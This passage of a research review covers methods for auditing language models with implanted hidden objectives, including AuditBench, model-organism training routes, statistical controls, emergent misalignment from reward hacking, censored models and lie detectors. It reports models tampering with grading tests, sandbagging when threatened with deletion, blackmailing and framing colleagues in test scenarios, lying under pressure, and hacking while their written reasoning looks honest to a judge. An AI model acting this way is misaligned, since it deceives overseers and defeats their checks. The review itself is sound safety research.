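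Running the agent on the original Llama would help a little, because scoring the agent's ten guesses against all 14 behaviours would show how often each one comes up by chance. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't remove Llama's existing quirks, so some guesses could accurately describe the original model. A sham model trained on documents about PRISM-4 would be a better control.

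To test the training-text explanation, researchers could build a particularly demanding sham from documents in which investigators test PRISM-4 for a preference for Russia's interests and find none. These documents would contain nearly the same names and topics as the ones that implant the preference. If the model trained on them didn't acquire the preference, any method that still gave a positive result would be responding to the text. Researchers would have to check the model's behaviour first, because it might learn the preference even from documents that deny it.

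In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) show how much a matched control can change the interpretation of a result. They trained five small Qwen models to misbehave, for example by ignoring an obvious danger, when the system prompt suggests that nobody will review the answers. For each model, they also trained a control to behave properly whatever the system prompt suggests. They then tried ten ways of extracting a confession, with 100 completions per model for each. The models trained to misbehave and the controls appeared to confess at indistinguishable rates.

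The wording of the attacks helps explain this. In one, the researchers wrote the start of the model's reply so that it already agrees that it leaves out safety warnings and begins to say why. Almost any fluent continuation will then sound like a confession. Without the controls, an auditor could have counted these answers as successful detections.

In all five pairs, the organism did learn the behaviour faster than its control when Kane and colleagues fine-tuned 5% of each model's parameters on blatant examples of it. They also fine-tuned every organism on examples of every behaviour, and four of the five responded most strongly to their own. This second result is better evidence than the comparison with controls because all five organisms had been through similar training.

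Kane and colleagues compared AuditBench models with the original Qwen, so their tests don't fill the gap in that benchmark, but they do raise another doubt about it. They decided in advance to use only models that showed their intended behaviour on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen. Of 13 transcript-trained models with KTO concealment, seven passed. The six that failed included the models meant to flatter users and to favour Russia. If none of the measures detects anything in one of those models, the model may have very little of the behaviour to detect. Sheshadri and colleagues found in their own tests that all 56 Llama versions showed their behaviours more strongly than the original, so the problem may be smaller for those models.

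### Counting misses that the measures share

The most useful table would show how often behaviour, self-report and internal readings all miss the same objective. Nobody seems to have published one for language models with implanted objectives. AuditBench reports success for each tool on each model, which is a good start. If $b_i$, $r_i$ and $w_i$ are the success rates of a behavioural, a self-report and a white-box method on model $i$, their joint miss rate is

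$$J=\frac1{56}\sum_{i=1}^{56}(1-b_i)(1-r_i)(1-w_i)$$

as long as separate runs on the same model succeed or fail independently. Researchers could compare $J$ with the product of the three average miss rates, and then repeat the comparison using only document-trained models and only transcript-trained ones. If the excess of joint misses largely disappeared within each group, the training route would be its main source. If it remained, some behaviours might simply be harder to find by any method.

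The agent is another possible source of a shared artifact. Every configuration uses the same agent, so a mistake it tends to make will look like a failure of every tool. On a model that cheats at programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results, the autoencoder returned features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent didn't work out what these features meant and asked general questions about puzzles and code, so the benchmark recorded a failure even though the autoencoder had returned the relevant information.

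A joint-miss table should therefore also use each tool's output without the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues ran such tests, mainly to help develop the tools. In one, a language model reads all of a tool's output and makes ten guesses about the behaviour. In another, it judges whether individual outputs contain strong evidence of the behaviour. The drawback of the second test is that the model is given the answer.

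A study of medical software comes closest to the missing comparison. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), researchers planted flaws in 24 models that make predictions about patients. A language model that could only query these models found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs, and a conventional audit script found it in all 24 models. No flaw escaped both methods, but with only 24 models, the true rate at which both miss a flaw could still be as high as about 12%.

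In the same study, the language model reported an average of 17.3 problems per run on models without planted flaws, compared with 10.0 on flawed ones. The number also depended heavily on the type of model, ranging from 1.5 per run for one type to 22.5 for another. Planted flaws in prediction software are very different from objectives in a language model, but the results show that auditors can find nearly every planted defect and still produce reports that are of little use for telling whether a model has one.

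### How much evidence 896 runs contain

AuditBench's 896 runs per tool may be less useful for measuring shared failures than their number suggests, because they cover only 14 behaviours. Each behaviour has 64 runs, 16 on each of four models. If those 64 runs tend to succeed or fail together, most of them add little information about how the tool would do on a new behaviour.

They clearly do cluster. With ordinary chat, the agent identified concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs and deference to users in 17 of 64. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two runs on the same behaviour and $m$ the number of runs on each. The variance of the average success rate is then larger than it would be for independent runs by a factor called the *design effect*:

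$$D=1+(m-1)\rho$$

The 1 comes from each run's own variance, and the other term comes from its correlation with the $m-1$ other runs on the same behaviour. Dividing the number of runs by $D$ gives the number of independent runs that would be equally informative. Nobody has reported $\rho$ for AuditBench, but a value of 0.5 gives

$$D=1+63\times0.5=32.5,\qquad \frac{896}{32.5}\approx28$$

Other values give different answers, but all of them are far below 896 unless the correlation is very small:

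| Assumed correlation | Design effect | Effective number of runs | 95% margin around the 35.5% for ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 896 | ±3 points |
| 0.2 | 13.6 | 66 | ±12 points |
| 0.5 | 32.5 | 28 | ±18 points |
| 1 | 64 | 14 | ±25 points |

Comparisons between tools can be more precise than these margins suggest, because researchers test every tool on the same behaviours. If the same behaviours are hard to identify with both tools, that difficulty cancels when researchers subtract one success rate from the other. But changing the tool can also reverse which behaviours are harder to identify. With Petri's summaries, the agent identified deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, and concern for animal welfare in 37, down from 60.

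The difference between documents and transcripts is better supported. That comparison also uses the same 14 behaviours, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that document-trained models were consistently easier to audit across behaviours and types of tool. The data are much weaker on joint misses, because 28 effective runs are too few to distinguish the 6.9% and 1.1% rates in the earlier three-method example.

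More runs on the same 14 behaviours wouldn't solve this, because with a correlation of 0.5 even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 28 independent runs. Spreading the existing 896 runs over 56 behaviours, 16 runs each, would reduce the design effect to 8.5 and raise the effective number of runs to about 105. Researchers who want to know whether different measures fail together would therefore do better to implant more behaviours, with a sham for each training route.

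## Whether the training recipe changes detection when behaviour is held equal

In AuditBench, document-trained models were easier to audit than transcript-trained ones, but this may be partly because their behaviours were stronger. A model that flatters its user in nine replies out of ten gives every tool more to find than one that flatters in three out of ten. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't equalise the strength of the behaviours across training routes, so their comparison can't separate this effect from any trace the training itself left in the model.

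A simple model separates the two. Suppose a tool's detection rate on models from route $k$ is $s_k=a_k+b\,e_k$, where $e_k$ is how often those models show the behaviour and $a_k$ is the part that depends on the route alone. Two routes then differ by

$$s_1-s_2=(a_1-a_2)+b\,(e_1-e_2)$$

Suppose, for illustration, that models from the first route show the behaviour in 80% of relevant replies, models from the second show it in 50%, and $b=0.8$. The tool's detection rate will be 24 percentage points higher for the first group, even if both routes leave the same trace. If researchers train both groups to show the behaviour at the same rate, the second term is zero.

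*The Model Organism Lottery*, by Szablewski and colleagues, tests whether the training recipe changes detection when behaviour is held equal. They published it in July 2026 with 54 model organisms and later expanded it to 61, all based on OLMo or Gemma models with about one billion weights. Each organism has one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of bringing up submarines in military contexts. The researchers implanted each quirk by seven routes. Six fine-tune a finished model using one of three methods (DPO, training on transcripts, or training on synthetic documents), each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh is integrated training.

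### Equal strength, unequal training

The researchers measured strength as the share of replies that show the quirk when the prompt calls for it. A judge model read five replies to each of 400 prompts about, say, food or war. The researchers then adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data for each route, aiming to bring every organism within five points of the integrated one. In the first version, the OLMo organisms came out like this:

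| Quirk | Before implantation | After implantation, across routes |
|---|---|---|
| False cake facts | 1.7% | 20.2% to 29.2% |
| Italian food | 3.8% | 14.2% to 16.4% |
| Submarines | 18.2% | 70.7% to 73.7% |

The match is close except for the cake models trained on documents, which reached 20.2%, compared with 28.7% for the integrated one. The revised version reports somewhat different levels, such as 77.5% instead of 72.9% for the integrated Gemma submarine model.

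Two further checks looked for the quirk in replies where it doesn't belong. On ordinary prompts, the organisms showed it 1.15% of the time on average and 4.3% at most. The researchers also gave an investigator model the organisms' replies to 20 unrelated requests, such as a bedtime story about a shy robot, and asked it to guess the quirk. It almost always failed, except with the OLMo submarine models trained on documents. It guessed their quirk often enough that the researchers left them out of the main comparison.

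Matching models on the strength of a behaviour makes the amount of training unequal. In the first version, 368 preference pairs were enough to give OLMo its submarine habit by ordinary DPO, while the integrated model was trained on 385,283 pairs, of which about 7,000 concerned the quirk. Researchers can equalise the behaviour or the training, but generally not both. Equalising the behaviour is the better choice here because an auditor wants to know whether a quirk is equally easy to detect in two models that show it equally often.

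### Integrated training

Integrated training edits OLMo's preference data and reruns preference training on it. This is meant to show what a model would look like if its original training data had happened to favour the quirk. OLMo suits this because its developers published its training data.

Szablewski and colleagues changed the data differently for each quirk. For Italian food, they had a language model work an Italian dish into the preferred answer of existing pairs about food (about 1.2% of the data). For submarines, they took military questions from another dataset and rewrote the preferred answers (1.81%). For the cake facts, they generated new pairs in which the two answers differ only in one false fact (about 2.4%). They had first tried swapping the labels on pairs where only the rejected answer showed the quirk, but few pairs qualified, and a swap would reverse a label that originally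 reflected helpfulness or safety.

At these shares, there are roughly 40 to 80 ordinary examples for each quirk example. Expecting Italian food everywhere would do little to lower a model's training loss, because it would make the model's predictions worse on nearly all of the data. If the trace in narrowly trained models comes from a constant theme in their training data, integrated models should have a fainter trace.

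Gemma's original training data aren't public, so Szablewski and colleagues added OLMo's preference stage to the finished Gemma model and integrated the quirk there. This imitates natural training less closely than the OLMo version does. Even for OLMo, the method changes only one late stage of training. They expect quirks from earlier stages to be even harder to detect, but they haven't tested this.

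### What each tool found

The tools mostly compare an organism with the version of the model from before preference training. To find out how high a score could be by chance, the researchers applied each quirk's judge to organisms with a different quirk. If the submarine judge finds submarines in a cake model, for example, that is a false positive. A score counts only if it exceeds the *noise floor* set by these mismatched pairs. This is a fairly good control, since the other organisms went through the same kinds of training.

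For the activation oracles, the researchers ran each model on 20 prompts unrelated to the quirk and asked the oracle ten generic questions about the activation differences. An investigator that didn't know the quirk then read the oracle's answers and named a quirk. The false alarm rate was at most 6.4% in the middle layer and zero in a later one. Nearly all the false alarms came from one prompt about a dystopian future with intelligent machines.

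For steering, the investigator compared replies with and without the activation difference added, and a grader scored its guess from 1 to 5. The researchers steered each model as strongly as they could without making its text incoherent. That limit differs between models, which they say might explain some of the differences in score.

On both tools, the integrated model had essentially the lowest or second-lowest score for every quirk. If the order of the routes were random, it would rank this low on a given tool for all three OLMo quirks about 3% of the time ($\tfrac27\times\tfrac27\times\tfrac25$, as two submarine models are missing). The cake models weaken this evidence, because the tools generally did poorly on all of them, so ranking low there means little.

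The logit lens gives the most detailed numbers. The judge, which this time knew the quirk, picked out the relevant words among the 100 most probable tokens at each position, and the researchers added up their probabilities. These are the averages for OLMo in whichever of three layers scored highest:

| Route | Cake facts | Italian food | Submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 0.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
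| DPO, mixed data | 0.03% | 1.9% | 9.5% |
| DPO, quirk data only | 0.07% | 0.9% | 20.8% |
| Transcripts, mixed data | 0.01% | 0.1% | 16.2% |
| Transcripts, quirk data only | 0.04% | 0.09% | 68.7% |
| Documents, mixed data | 2.1% | 0.1% | Left out |
| Documents, quirk data only | 2.4% | 0.04% | Left out |

The submarine column is what the sceptics would predict. Fine-tuning on only submarine transcripts made the quirk about 20 times as readable as integrating it did, at nearly the same rate of behaviour. But the Italian-food column almost reverses the order, with a rank correlation of −0.9 across the five routes that both columns share. For the cake facts, documents score highest by a wide margin.

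Some of this disorder is noise. Many of the small values are below the noise floor, and the integrated Italian-food model's 2.4% comes from the middle layer, where, according to the paper, only the submarine readings exceed that floor. But the 68.7% for submarines can hardly be noise. Someone who had tested the logit lens only on that organism would have greatly overestimated how well it works on the others.

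Sparse autoencoders found very little. The researchers tried them on 12 Gemma organisms and counted how many of the most active features had labels related to the quirk. With unrelated prompts, only one organism exceeded the noise floor, with 6.2% against a floor of 5.7%. With prompts about military topics, all five submarine organisms exceeded it, but an auditor would have to know the topic already to choose those prompts. The first version of the paper included the autoencoders among its main results, while the revised version moves them to an appendix and adds the Jacobian lens to the comparison.

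Szablewski and colleagues report that, across the tools and quirks that gave usable readings, the most readable organism scored 1.2 to 20.4 times as high as the least readable one. Their error bars for the oracles are probably too narrow, because the 240 investigator calls for each organism reuse the same descriptions and the reported score is from the better of two layers. The revised paper acknowledges this. An auditor who didn't know the answer also couldn't tell which layer was better.

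### Data, base models and reference models

The way the training data was produced affected detection even when the quirk and the training route stayed the same. The researchers retrained the submarine model organisms on pairs that a language model had generated from scratch, instead of pairs adapted from an existing dataset. The new organisms brought up submarines about as often, but the quirk was harder to detect with all three tools and for every route the researchers tried. The size of the gap varied, and so did the ranking of the routes by detectability. Nobody has worked out which feature of the data caused the difference.

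This complicates the comparison between quirks. The cake, Italian-food and submarine organisms differ in topic, in strength and in how the researchers produced the data, so any of the three might explain the reversed order in the table. A benchmark that reports results "for DPO" should also describe how the data was produced, since that can matter a great deal.

Changing the base model sometimes changed the order of the routes as well. The first version compares OLMo and Gemma on two quirks with two tools, and finds similar orders in two of the four cases and substantially different orders in the other two. Shuffling the training data made little difference, but the researchers had the resources to repeat the training only for the cake organisms, whose scores were all low and so had little room to vary.

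Access to an earlier version of the model had a much larger effect. In the submarine model trained only on transcripts, the relevant words had a probability of 68.7% when the researchers subtracted the earlier version's activations, but about 0.001% when they read the model's own activations in the same layer. An activation from a sentence about hobbies mostly encodes what comes next in that sentence, and subtraction removes this and leaves what training changed. The oracles also did worse without the earlier version. They did about equally badly on the Italian-food models from every training route, although subtraction had revealed very large differences between these models.

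Sparse autoencoders had a different problem without a reference model. On prompts about food or war, even the original Gemma exceeded the noise floor, presumably because a question about war activates features for naval warfare in any model. An auditor who had only the finished model organism could have mistaken this activation for a quirk.

The training recipe may therefore affect detection most when auditors can compare two versions of a model. Outsiders who have only one version may have tools too weak for the recipe to make much difference.

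### Distilled organisms

Two organisms can bring up submarines equally often and still behave differently. One might mention them in a single clause while the other spends three paragraphs on them, and the judge would count both as showing the quirk. Such differences could explain some of the variation in readability.

The revised version addresses the problem by using *distilled organisms*, or students, each trained to imitate the answers of an existing organism, its teacher. If a teacher is readable because of how it behaves, a student that copies the behaviour should be readable too. If the teacher is readable because of its training route, students should be similarly readable whichever route their teachers took, because all students learn from transcripts.

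Szablewski and colleagues trained 96 students, using OLMo students for Gemma teachers and Gemma students for OLMo teachers. They stopped training each student when it showed the quirk about as often as its teacher. They excluded eight students whose teachers were the document-trained submarine models and one that wrote incoherently, which left 87.

Activation oracles identified the quirk in students 16.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% for directly trained organisms, even though both showed the quirk at about the same rate. This is good evidence that how often a model shows a behaviour doesn't determine how easily the behaviour can be detected from its activations.

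One plausible reason is that the students' data were more varied. The researchers kept all of a teacher's answers to questions on the relevant topic, whether or not they showed the quirk. An Italian-food teacher favours Italian food in perhaps one answer in seven, so most of the answers its students were trained on don't mention Italian food, while every transcript in the directly trained organism's quirk data does. The students' training is therefore a little closer to integrated training than you might expect from the word "transcripts".

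Distillation doesn't always hide a quirk, however. Twelve of the students had teachers that were ordinary models prompted with an instruction, such as to mention submarines when the user asks about war. Oracles detected the quirks of these teachers very well, and did better on their students than on the other students. But the prompted teachers also showed their quirks in 1.5% to 12.5% of unrelated replies, and some of the students were easy to identify from their ordinary answers. The oracles may have been detecting this same spread of the quirks into unrelated replies.

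### Why two studies disagree about mixing

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues found that mixing in a little unrelated text greatly weakened the trace. Szablewski and colleagues mixed in far more, one unrelated example for every quirk example, and found no consistent effect. In the first version of their paper, mixing made the quirk harder for oracles to identify in four cases and easier in two. In the revised version, the score fell in two of eight comparisons, rose in two and stayed the same in four.

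The most obvious difference is that Minder and colleagues didn't hold the strength of the implanted belief constant, so mixing could have weakened the trace either directly or by weakening the belief. A weaker belief can't be the whole explanation, because their Qwen and Gemma models mostly kept the belief and still became much harder to read.

To match the strength of mixed and unmixed organisms, Szablewski and colleagues also had to train them differently. Sample counts from the first version show how, for some of the OLMo organisms:

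| Organism | Quirk examples, unmixed | Quirk examples, mixed | Learning rate with mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake facts, DPO | 2,688 | 6,752 | Same |
| Cake facts, transcripts | 3,584 | 3,360 | Same |
| Italian food, DPO | 2,560 | 128 | Ten times as high |
| Italian food, documents | 224 | 576 | Twice as high |
| Submarines, transcripts | 1,040 | 1,520 | Same |

In four of the eight OLMo pairs, the mixed organism was trained on more quirk examples than its unmixed counterpart. The extra quirk training could restore some of the trace that the unrelated data removed. The DPO-trained Italian-food pair is especially hard to interpret. Its logit-lens reading was 0.9% without mixing and 1.9% with it, but the two models also differed in batch size and, by a factor of ten, in learning rate.

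The size of the datasets may matter even more. The cake-fact organisms in the *Lottery* learned from about a thousand documents or fewer, compared with 40,000 in the earlier study. Minder and colleagues found that using fewer documents is enough to weaken the trace, so mixing may have had little left to remove. The tools also generally did poorly on the cake organisms, and scores already near zero have little room to fall.

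Several smaller differences could contribute. The earlier study took its readings from the first five tokens of web text, while the later one used conversations and, for the logit lens, the end of the user's prompt and the start of the reply. The unrelated data also differed. For DPO and transcripts, Szablewski and colleagues took it from a set of conversations that they later found was about 36% duplicates, so the mixture was less varied than its size suggests.

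The two results are compatible if mixing works mainly on large, repetitive document sets and the extra training needed to keep the behaviour partly cancels its effect. A direct test would use the 40,000 documents from the earlier study, vary the share of web text, and train a model on each mix until the belief was equally strong in all of them. Until then, researchers shouldn't assume that a mixed organism is a harder test than an unmixed one.

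### How far the result reaches

The *Lottery* makes a strong case that a tool's score on one organism poorly predicts its score on another with the same quirk. Whether the low scores come from weak tools or from how the organisms were built is less clear. In an abstract for the ICML machine learning conference, Szablewski and colleagues listed as their first finding that current methods are less capable than earlier work suggested. The July paper instead leads with the effect of how researchers build the organisms. The low scores fit both explanations, since a better tool might find the quirk however the organism was built.

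The quirks are also very different from hidden objectives. If a small model suggests Italian food in 15% of its food answers, up from about 4%, an auditor who overlooks this has missed only a small change. Models this small may be unable to hold the kind of objective that worries safety researchers. The researchers behind the study chose harmless quirks deliberately and want the work repeated with larger models and more serious behaviours.

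They also matched strength at only one level per quirk. Tools did better on quirks that appeared more often, but those quirks also differ in topic, so their results can't be used to estimate $b$ in the formula above. Training the submarine model by each route to show its quirk at rates of, say, 30%, 50% and 70% would show how much strength matters and whether the ranking of the routes depends on it.

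The study's main limitation on the question of a shared artifact is that all the tools it compares use internals. Nobody interviewed the organisms about their quirks. The behavioural check confirmed that ordinary replies revealed almost nothing, so behaviour had little chance to vary along with the internal readings. The study therefore shows that the recipe affects internal evidence, but it can't show that the same trace affects behaviour or self-reports.

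The most suggestive evidence comes from the document-trained OLMo submarine models, which the researchers excluded. These models mentioned submarines about as often as the others when the topic was military, but an investigator could often identify the quirk from their answers to unrelated requests. In these models, the training route changed the behavioural evidence even when the quirk was equally strong. Excluding them was right for a study of internal tools, because an investigator reading steered text could have identified the quirk without the steering. But a study of shared artifacts would need to keep such models and test whether their internal readings and self-reports are also unusually revealing.

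## Whether error rates carry over to objectives nobody implanted

The same quirk at the same strength can be easy or hard to detect depending on how researchers trained it into the model. Nobody designs the training process to produce an accidental objective, so a tool's score on models with implanted objectives might not apply to it at all. How much the score carries over depends on what an auditor wants to claim.

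The most ambitious claim is that error rates carry over, so that a method that catches 78% of organisms would also catch about 78% of naturally misaligned models. Checking this would require a representative, reliably labeled sample of naturally misaligned models, which nobody seems to have. AuditBench provides indirect evidence against the claim, since the average success rate on the easiest type of organism was more than twice the rate on the hardest. If the rate varies this much between artificial training recipes, there is little reason to expect it to hold for models that became misaligned naturally.

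A ranking of methods might carry over even if the error rates don't. Suppose interviews catch 70% of organisms but only 30% of natural cases, while a probe catches 50% of organisms and 20% of natural cases. The organism rates would greatly overstate how well both methods work on natural cases, but an auditor who relied on them to choose interviews would still have chosen the better method. To test whether a ranking carries over, researchers need to try the same tools on both kinds of case, but they don't need a representative sample. Rankings may not carry over either, since Sheshadri and colleagues found that the effectiveness of tools varied with the training configuration.

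The most modest claim is that a method can work at all. One clear success on an objective nobody implanted would establish this, even if the method failed on another.

### Misalignment that grows out of reward hacking

A model *reward hacks* when it gets a high score without doing the task, for example by tampering with the tests that grade its code. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that models which learned to reward hack during reinforcement learning also misbehaved in unrelated situations. The training had rewarded only the hacks, so the wider misbehaviour is closer to a case where nobody implanted the objective than anything in AuditBench is.

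In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the work at the UK AI Security Institute with two families of open models, OLMo and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. They gave the models programming problems in an environment where three different hacks were possible. Both main variants still involve some implantation, because the models learn about the hacks from the researchers. In the prompted variant, the system prompt describes the hacks and asks the model not to use them. In the document variant, the model trains on about 70,000 synthetic documents about the hacks before reinforcement learning.

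The models usually learned to hack, but the misalignment that followed was inconsistent. With documents, both OLMo models learned the hacks and neither GPT-OSS model did. The researchers ran each model twice with different random seeds and averaged its rate of misbehaviour over six tests. The smaller OLMo model averaged 12.8% in one run and 10.0% in the other, and the larger one averaged 6.3% and 5.7%. In the 12.8% run, the model misbehaved 65% of the time on the Frame Colleague test, which accounts for 10.8 of the 12.8 points. In the other run, its rate on that test was 39%.

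Golechha and colleagues also ran the same reinforcement learning with the hacks disabled, which is a good sham control for that stage. The smaller OLMo became slightly more misaligned even in this control, so the increase it showed with the hacks enabled is less certain. Document training alone, before any reinforcement learning, raised the misalignment scores of the larger OLMo and the larger GPT-OSS, an effect MacDiarmid and colleagues had not found. Some of the misalignment in this supposedly natural case may therefore come from training on documents about reward hacking.

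Researchers can be nearly certain that a model hacks, because they built the loopholes and can check whether a program uses them. They can be less certain that a model is misaligned, because that label depends on a judge model, and the original tests sometimes counted gibberish, confusion or academic discussion as misalignment until Golechha and colleagues corrected them. They can be less certain still that a model has a misaligned objective, since it could frame a colleague without having any stable aim.

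Golechha and colleagues argue that if a model organism's training resembles the way a dangerous model might come about, the two models' internal representations should roughly match. This is a reasonable argument for expecting white-box results to transfer. However, their own runs gave quite different results when only the base model or the random seed changed, so a rough resemblance in training may not be enough for results to transfer.

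They also found that when reinforcement learning included a high penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, models more often tried to solve the problem properly in their written reasoning and then hacked anyway. A judge that reads the reasoning could easily miss this, which is another reason not to rely on the chain-of-thought judge's good score on the organisms of Cooney and colleagues.

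### Censorship trained in by developers

Chinese developers train their models to avoid or deny certain political facts for reasons unrelated to testing auditing tools. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) used two Qwen3 models as test cases in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*. They had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 sensitive topics, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, and kept the 100 that the larger Qwen model answered least accurately. They used ten to tune their techniques and 90 to test them. As a reference, they extracted over 1,500 facts from the answers of an uncensored model, GPT-4.1-mini, and had a third model verify them.

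An answer counts as concealment only if it is false and the model has learned the correct answer. It is fairly easy to show that an answer is false. The evidence that the models have learned the correct answers is that they sometimes give them, and that further training can get them to state more of the facts. After honesty training on unrelated topics, the smaller Qwen gave 73% of the reference facts across ten answers per question, up from 26%. The honesty training data didn't contain those facts, so the model must have learned them earlier. This doesn't show that it had retrieved them each time it gave a false answer.

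Training on ordinary chat data also made the Qwen models more truthful, possibly by weakening the censorship. The same kind of weakening spoiled the audit of the secret side constraint models, but it doesn't spoil the audit of a censored model, because the auditor wants the suppressed facts, which the model retains after the censorship is gone.

To score lie detectors, Casademunt and colleagues labelled an answer truthful only if it gave more than half of the reference facts, contradicted none of them and got an honesty score above 50 out of 100. They left out answers for which these criteria disagreed. Leaving these out makes the labels more reliable but removes the ambiguous cases that a real auditor would face. The researchers report qualitatively similar results with other definitions.

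### Traits passed on by distillation

Developers often train a new model on an existing model's answers, which can pass on unwanted traits. In a 2026 experiment, researchers trained a small Llama base model on Qwen's answers to 20,000 ordinary prompts. The share of reference facts it denied on the censorship questions rose from about 1% to about 35%, even though a classifier had removed the only four examples it found that touched on sensitive Chinese topics.

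Other traits transferred less predictably. A tendency to express distress passed from a Gemma model to a Qwen base model, again despite filtering. A tendency to blackmail people in a test scenario passed to one student, whose blackmail rate rose from about 5% to 26%, but not to another.

These students are fairly close to what a developer might produce by accident. Comparing them with students of a different teacher makes it likely that a trait came from their teacher, but how to interpret the trait is less clear. The small Llama may never have known the facts it denies, or it may now believe Qwen's version, and either way it isn't lying. The experiments measured only behaviour, so they provide no error rates for self-report or internal tools.

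### Lies from models nobody altered

*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) studied open models without implanting anything in them. The researchers asked each model a question neutrally, recorded the answer, and asked again under pressure. They treated the second answer as a candidate lie if it contradicted the first. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples across 12 settings and eight model families.

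Some settings pressure the model by giving it a role, using scenarios from *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which separates honesty (saying what one believes) from accuracy (believing what is true). In one scenario, a model acting as a family's publicist denies a criminal conviction that it confirms when asked neutrally. In a chess setting, the system prompt threatens to delete the model if it plays too well, and the model picks a worse move. In another setting, a few examples teach the model that a star marks the correct option. It then picks a starred wrong answer and justifies the choice without mentioning the star. Other settings test whether the model changes its answer to agree with the user, and in some debates the model is told to lie.

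The researchers then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer whether the assistant in a transcript had lied. They trained each detector on half of the lie types and tested it on both halves. They scored the detectors by AUROC, the share of pairs of one lie and one honest answer in which the lie gets the higher score, with ties counting as half. Suppose a detector gives three lies scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three honest answers scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The lie scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is $7/9\approx0.78$.

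Fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on familiar lie types, but the AUROC reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new types, barely better than prompting alone. Neither more training nor combining more datasets closed the gap.

AUROC measures ranking, so it doesn't depend on where anyone sets the threshold for a flag, but for the same reason it isn't an error rate. The practical difference can be larger than the scores suggest. If the scores of lies and honest answers follow bell curves of equal width, the detection rates are:

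| AUROC | Lies caught with 5% false alarms | Lies caught with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 10% | 2% |
| 0.72 | 21% | 7% |
| 0.95 | 75% | 50% |

Real scores may not follow such curves, but a detector that catches half of familiar lies could plausibly catch only one in 14 lies of a new type.

Whether a detector worked on a given type seemed to depend on how much that type superficially resembled the one it was trained on. A detector trained on models denying an ability in one kind of task also caught models deliberately losing at chess. Detectors trained on other types rarely caught such underperformance, and training on factual lies did not help with role-play. Hopkins and colleagues suspect that the detectors learned the typical form of each setting rather than anything about deception.

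Nobody had implanted anything in these models, but the detectors' accuracy still didn't carry over from one kind of lie to another. So if a detector does worse on natural lies than on organisms, implantation is only one possible reason.

The more modest claim, that lie detection can work on unaltered models, is well supported. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 on its own lies without any fine-tuning. That score is probably inflated, because some of the transcripts include the instruction to lie.

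### Why more natural cases have less certain labels

Hopkins and colleagues first labelled cases using simple signals, such as whether an answer changed under pressure. They then had GPT-5 review the cases with full information about the correct answers, and this changed about 25% of the labels. For *self-sycophancy*, in which a model judges a text differently when told that it wrote the text, 46% of the labels changed. One reason was that the first method counted every change towards the user's view as a lie, even though a hint about the user's opinion sometimes changes a model's answer at random, in either direction.

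The review has its own errors. GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on all ten of the sycophancy cases she labelled, eight of ten factual lies, seven of ten misleading explanations and six of ten games. With only ten cases per category, eight agreements are compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The researchers say they find even their best labels difficult to trust.

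This reflects a general trade-off. An organism's label comes from its training record. With a natural case, researchers have to infer the label from the model's behaviour, so the criterion becomes another goal measure:

| Case | What researchers can establish well | What remains doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Model organism | What the training was meant to implant | Whether the model acquired it, and whether it resembles natural cases |
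| Reward hacking | Whether a program uses a known loophole | Whether wider misbehaviour reflects an aim, and how much comes from the documents |
| Censored model | That an answer is false and the model can produce the truth | Whether the model believed otherwise when it answered |
| Distilled trait | That the student behaves differently from one with another teacher | Whether it knows better or has any aim |
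| Pressured lie | That two answers conflict | Whether the model lied, changed its mind or played a part |

The trade-off would be less severe for a company that censors its own model, because it could consult its training records and produce more reliable labels than outsiders could.

Wrong labels can distort a comparison here just as they do when organisms lack the objective on their label. Suppose researchers test two detectors on 100 answers labelled as lies, of which 25 are really honest changes of mind. Detector A responds to lying. It flags 90% of real lies and 10% of honest changes of mind. Detector B mostly responds to agreement with the user, so it flags 75% of the lies and 80% of the changes of mind. Their measured sensitivities are

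$$A:\;0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.70,\qquad B:\;0.75\times0.75+0.25\times0.8\approx0.76$$

| | True sensitivity | Measured sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 90% | 70% |
| Detector B | 75% | 76% |

Label errors lower the better detector's score by 20 points and make the worse one score higher. Researchers who had already measured A at 90% on organisms with correct labels would conclude that it does much worse on natural lies, although the detector had not changed.

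Label errors probably don't explain why the fine-tuned detectors did so badly on new lie types, however. If a share $a$ of labelled lies are honest and a share $b$ of labelled honest answers are lies, and these errors are unrelated to the detector's scores, then

$$\text{measured AUROC}=\tfrac12+(1-a-b)\left(\text{true AUROC}-\tfrac12\right)$$

Label errors would lower a true AUROC of 0.95 to 0.725 only if $a+b$ were 0.5, for example if a quarter of the labels on each side were still wrong after the review. Even a perfect detector can't score above $1-(a+b)/2$, so the 0.95 measured on familiar types means that either $a+b$ is at most 0.1 there or the detector has learned to predict the labelling errors themselves. The detector could have learned this because its training labels came from the same process, and it would then do worse on types with different errors.

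### The same tools on implanted and unimplanted cases

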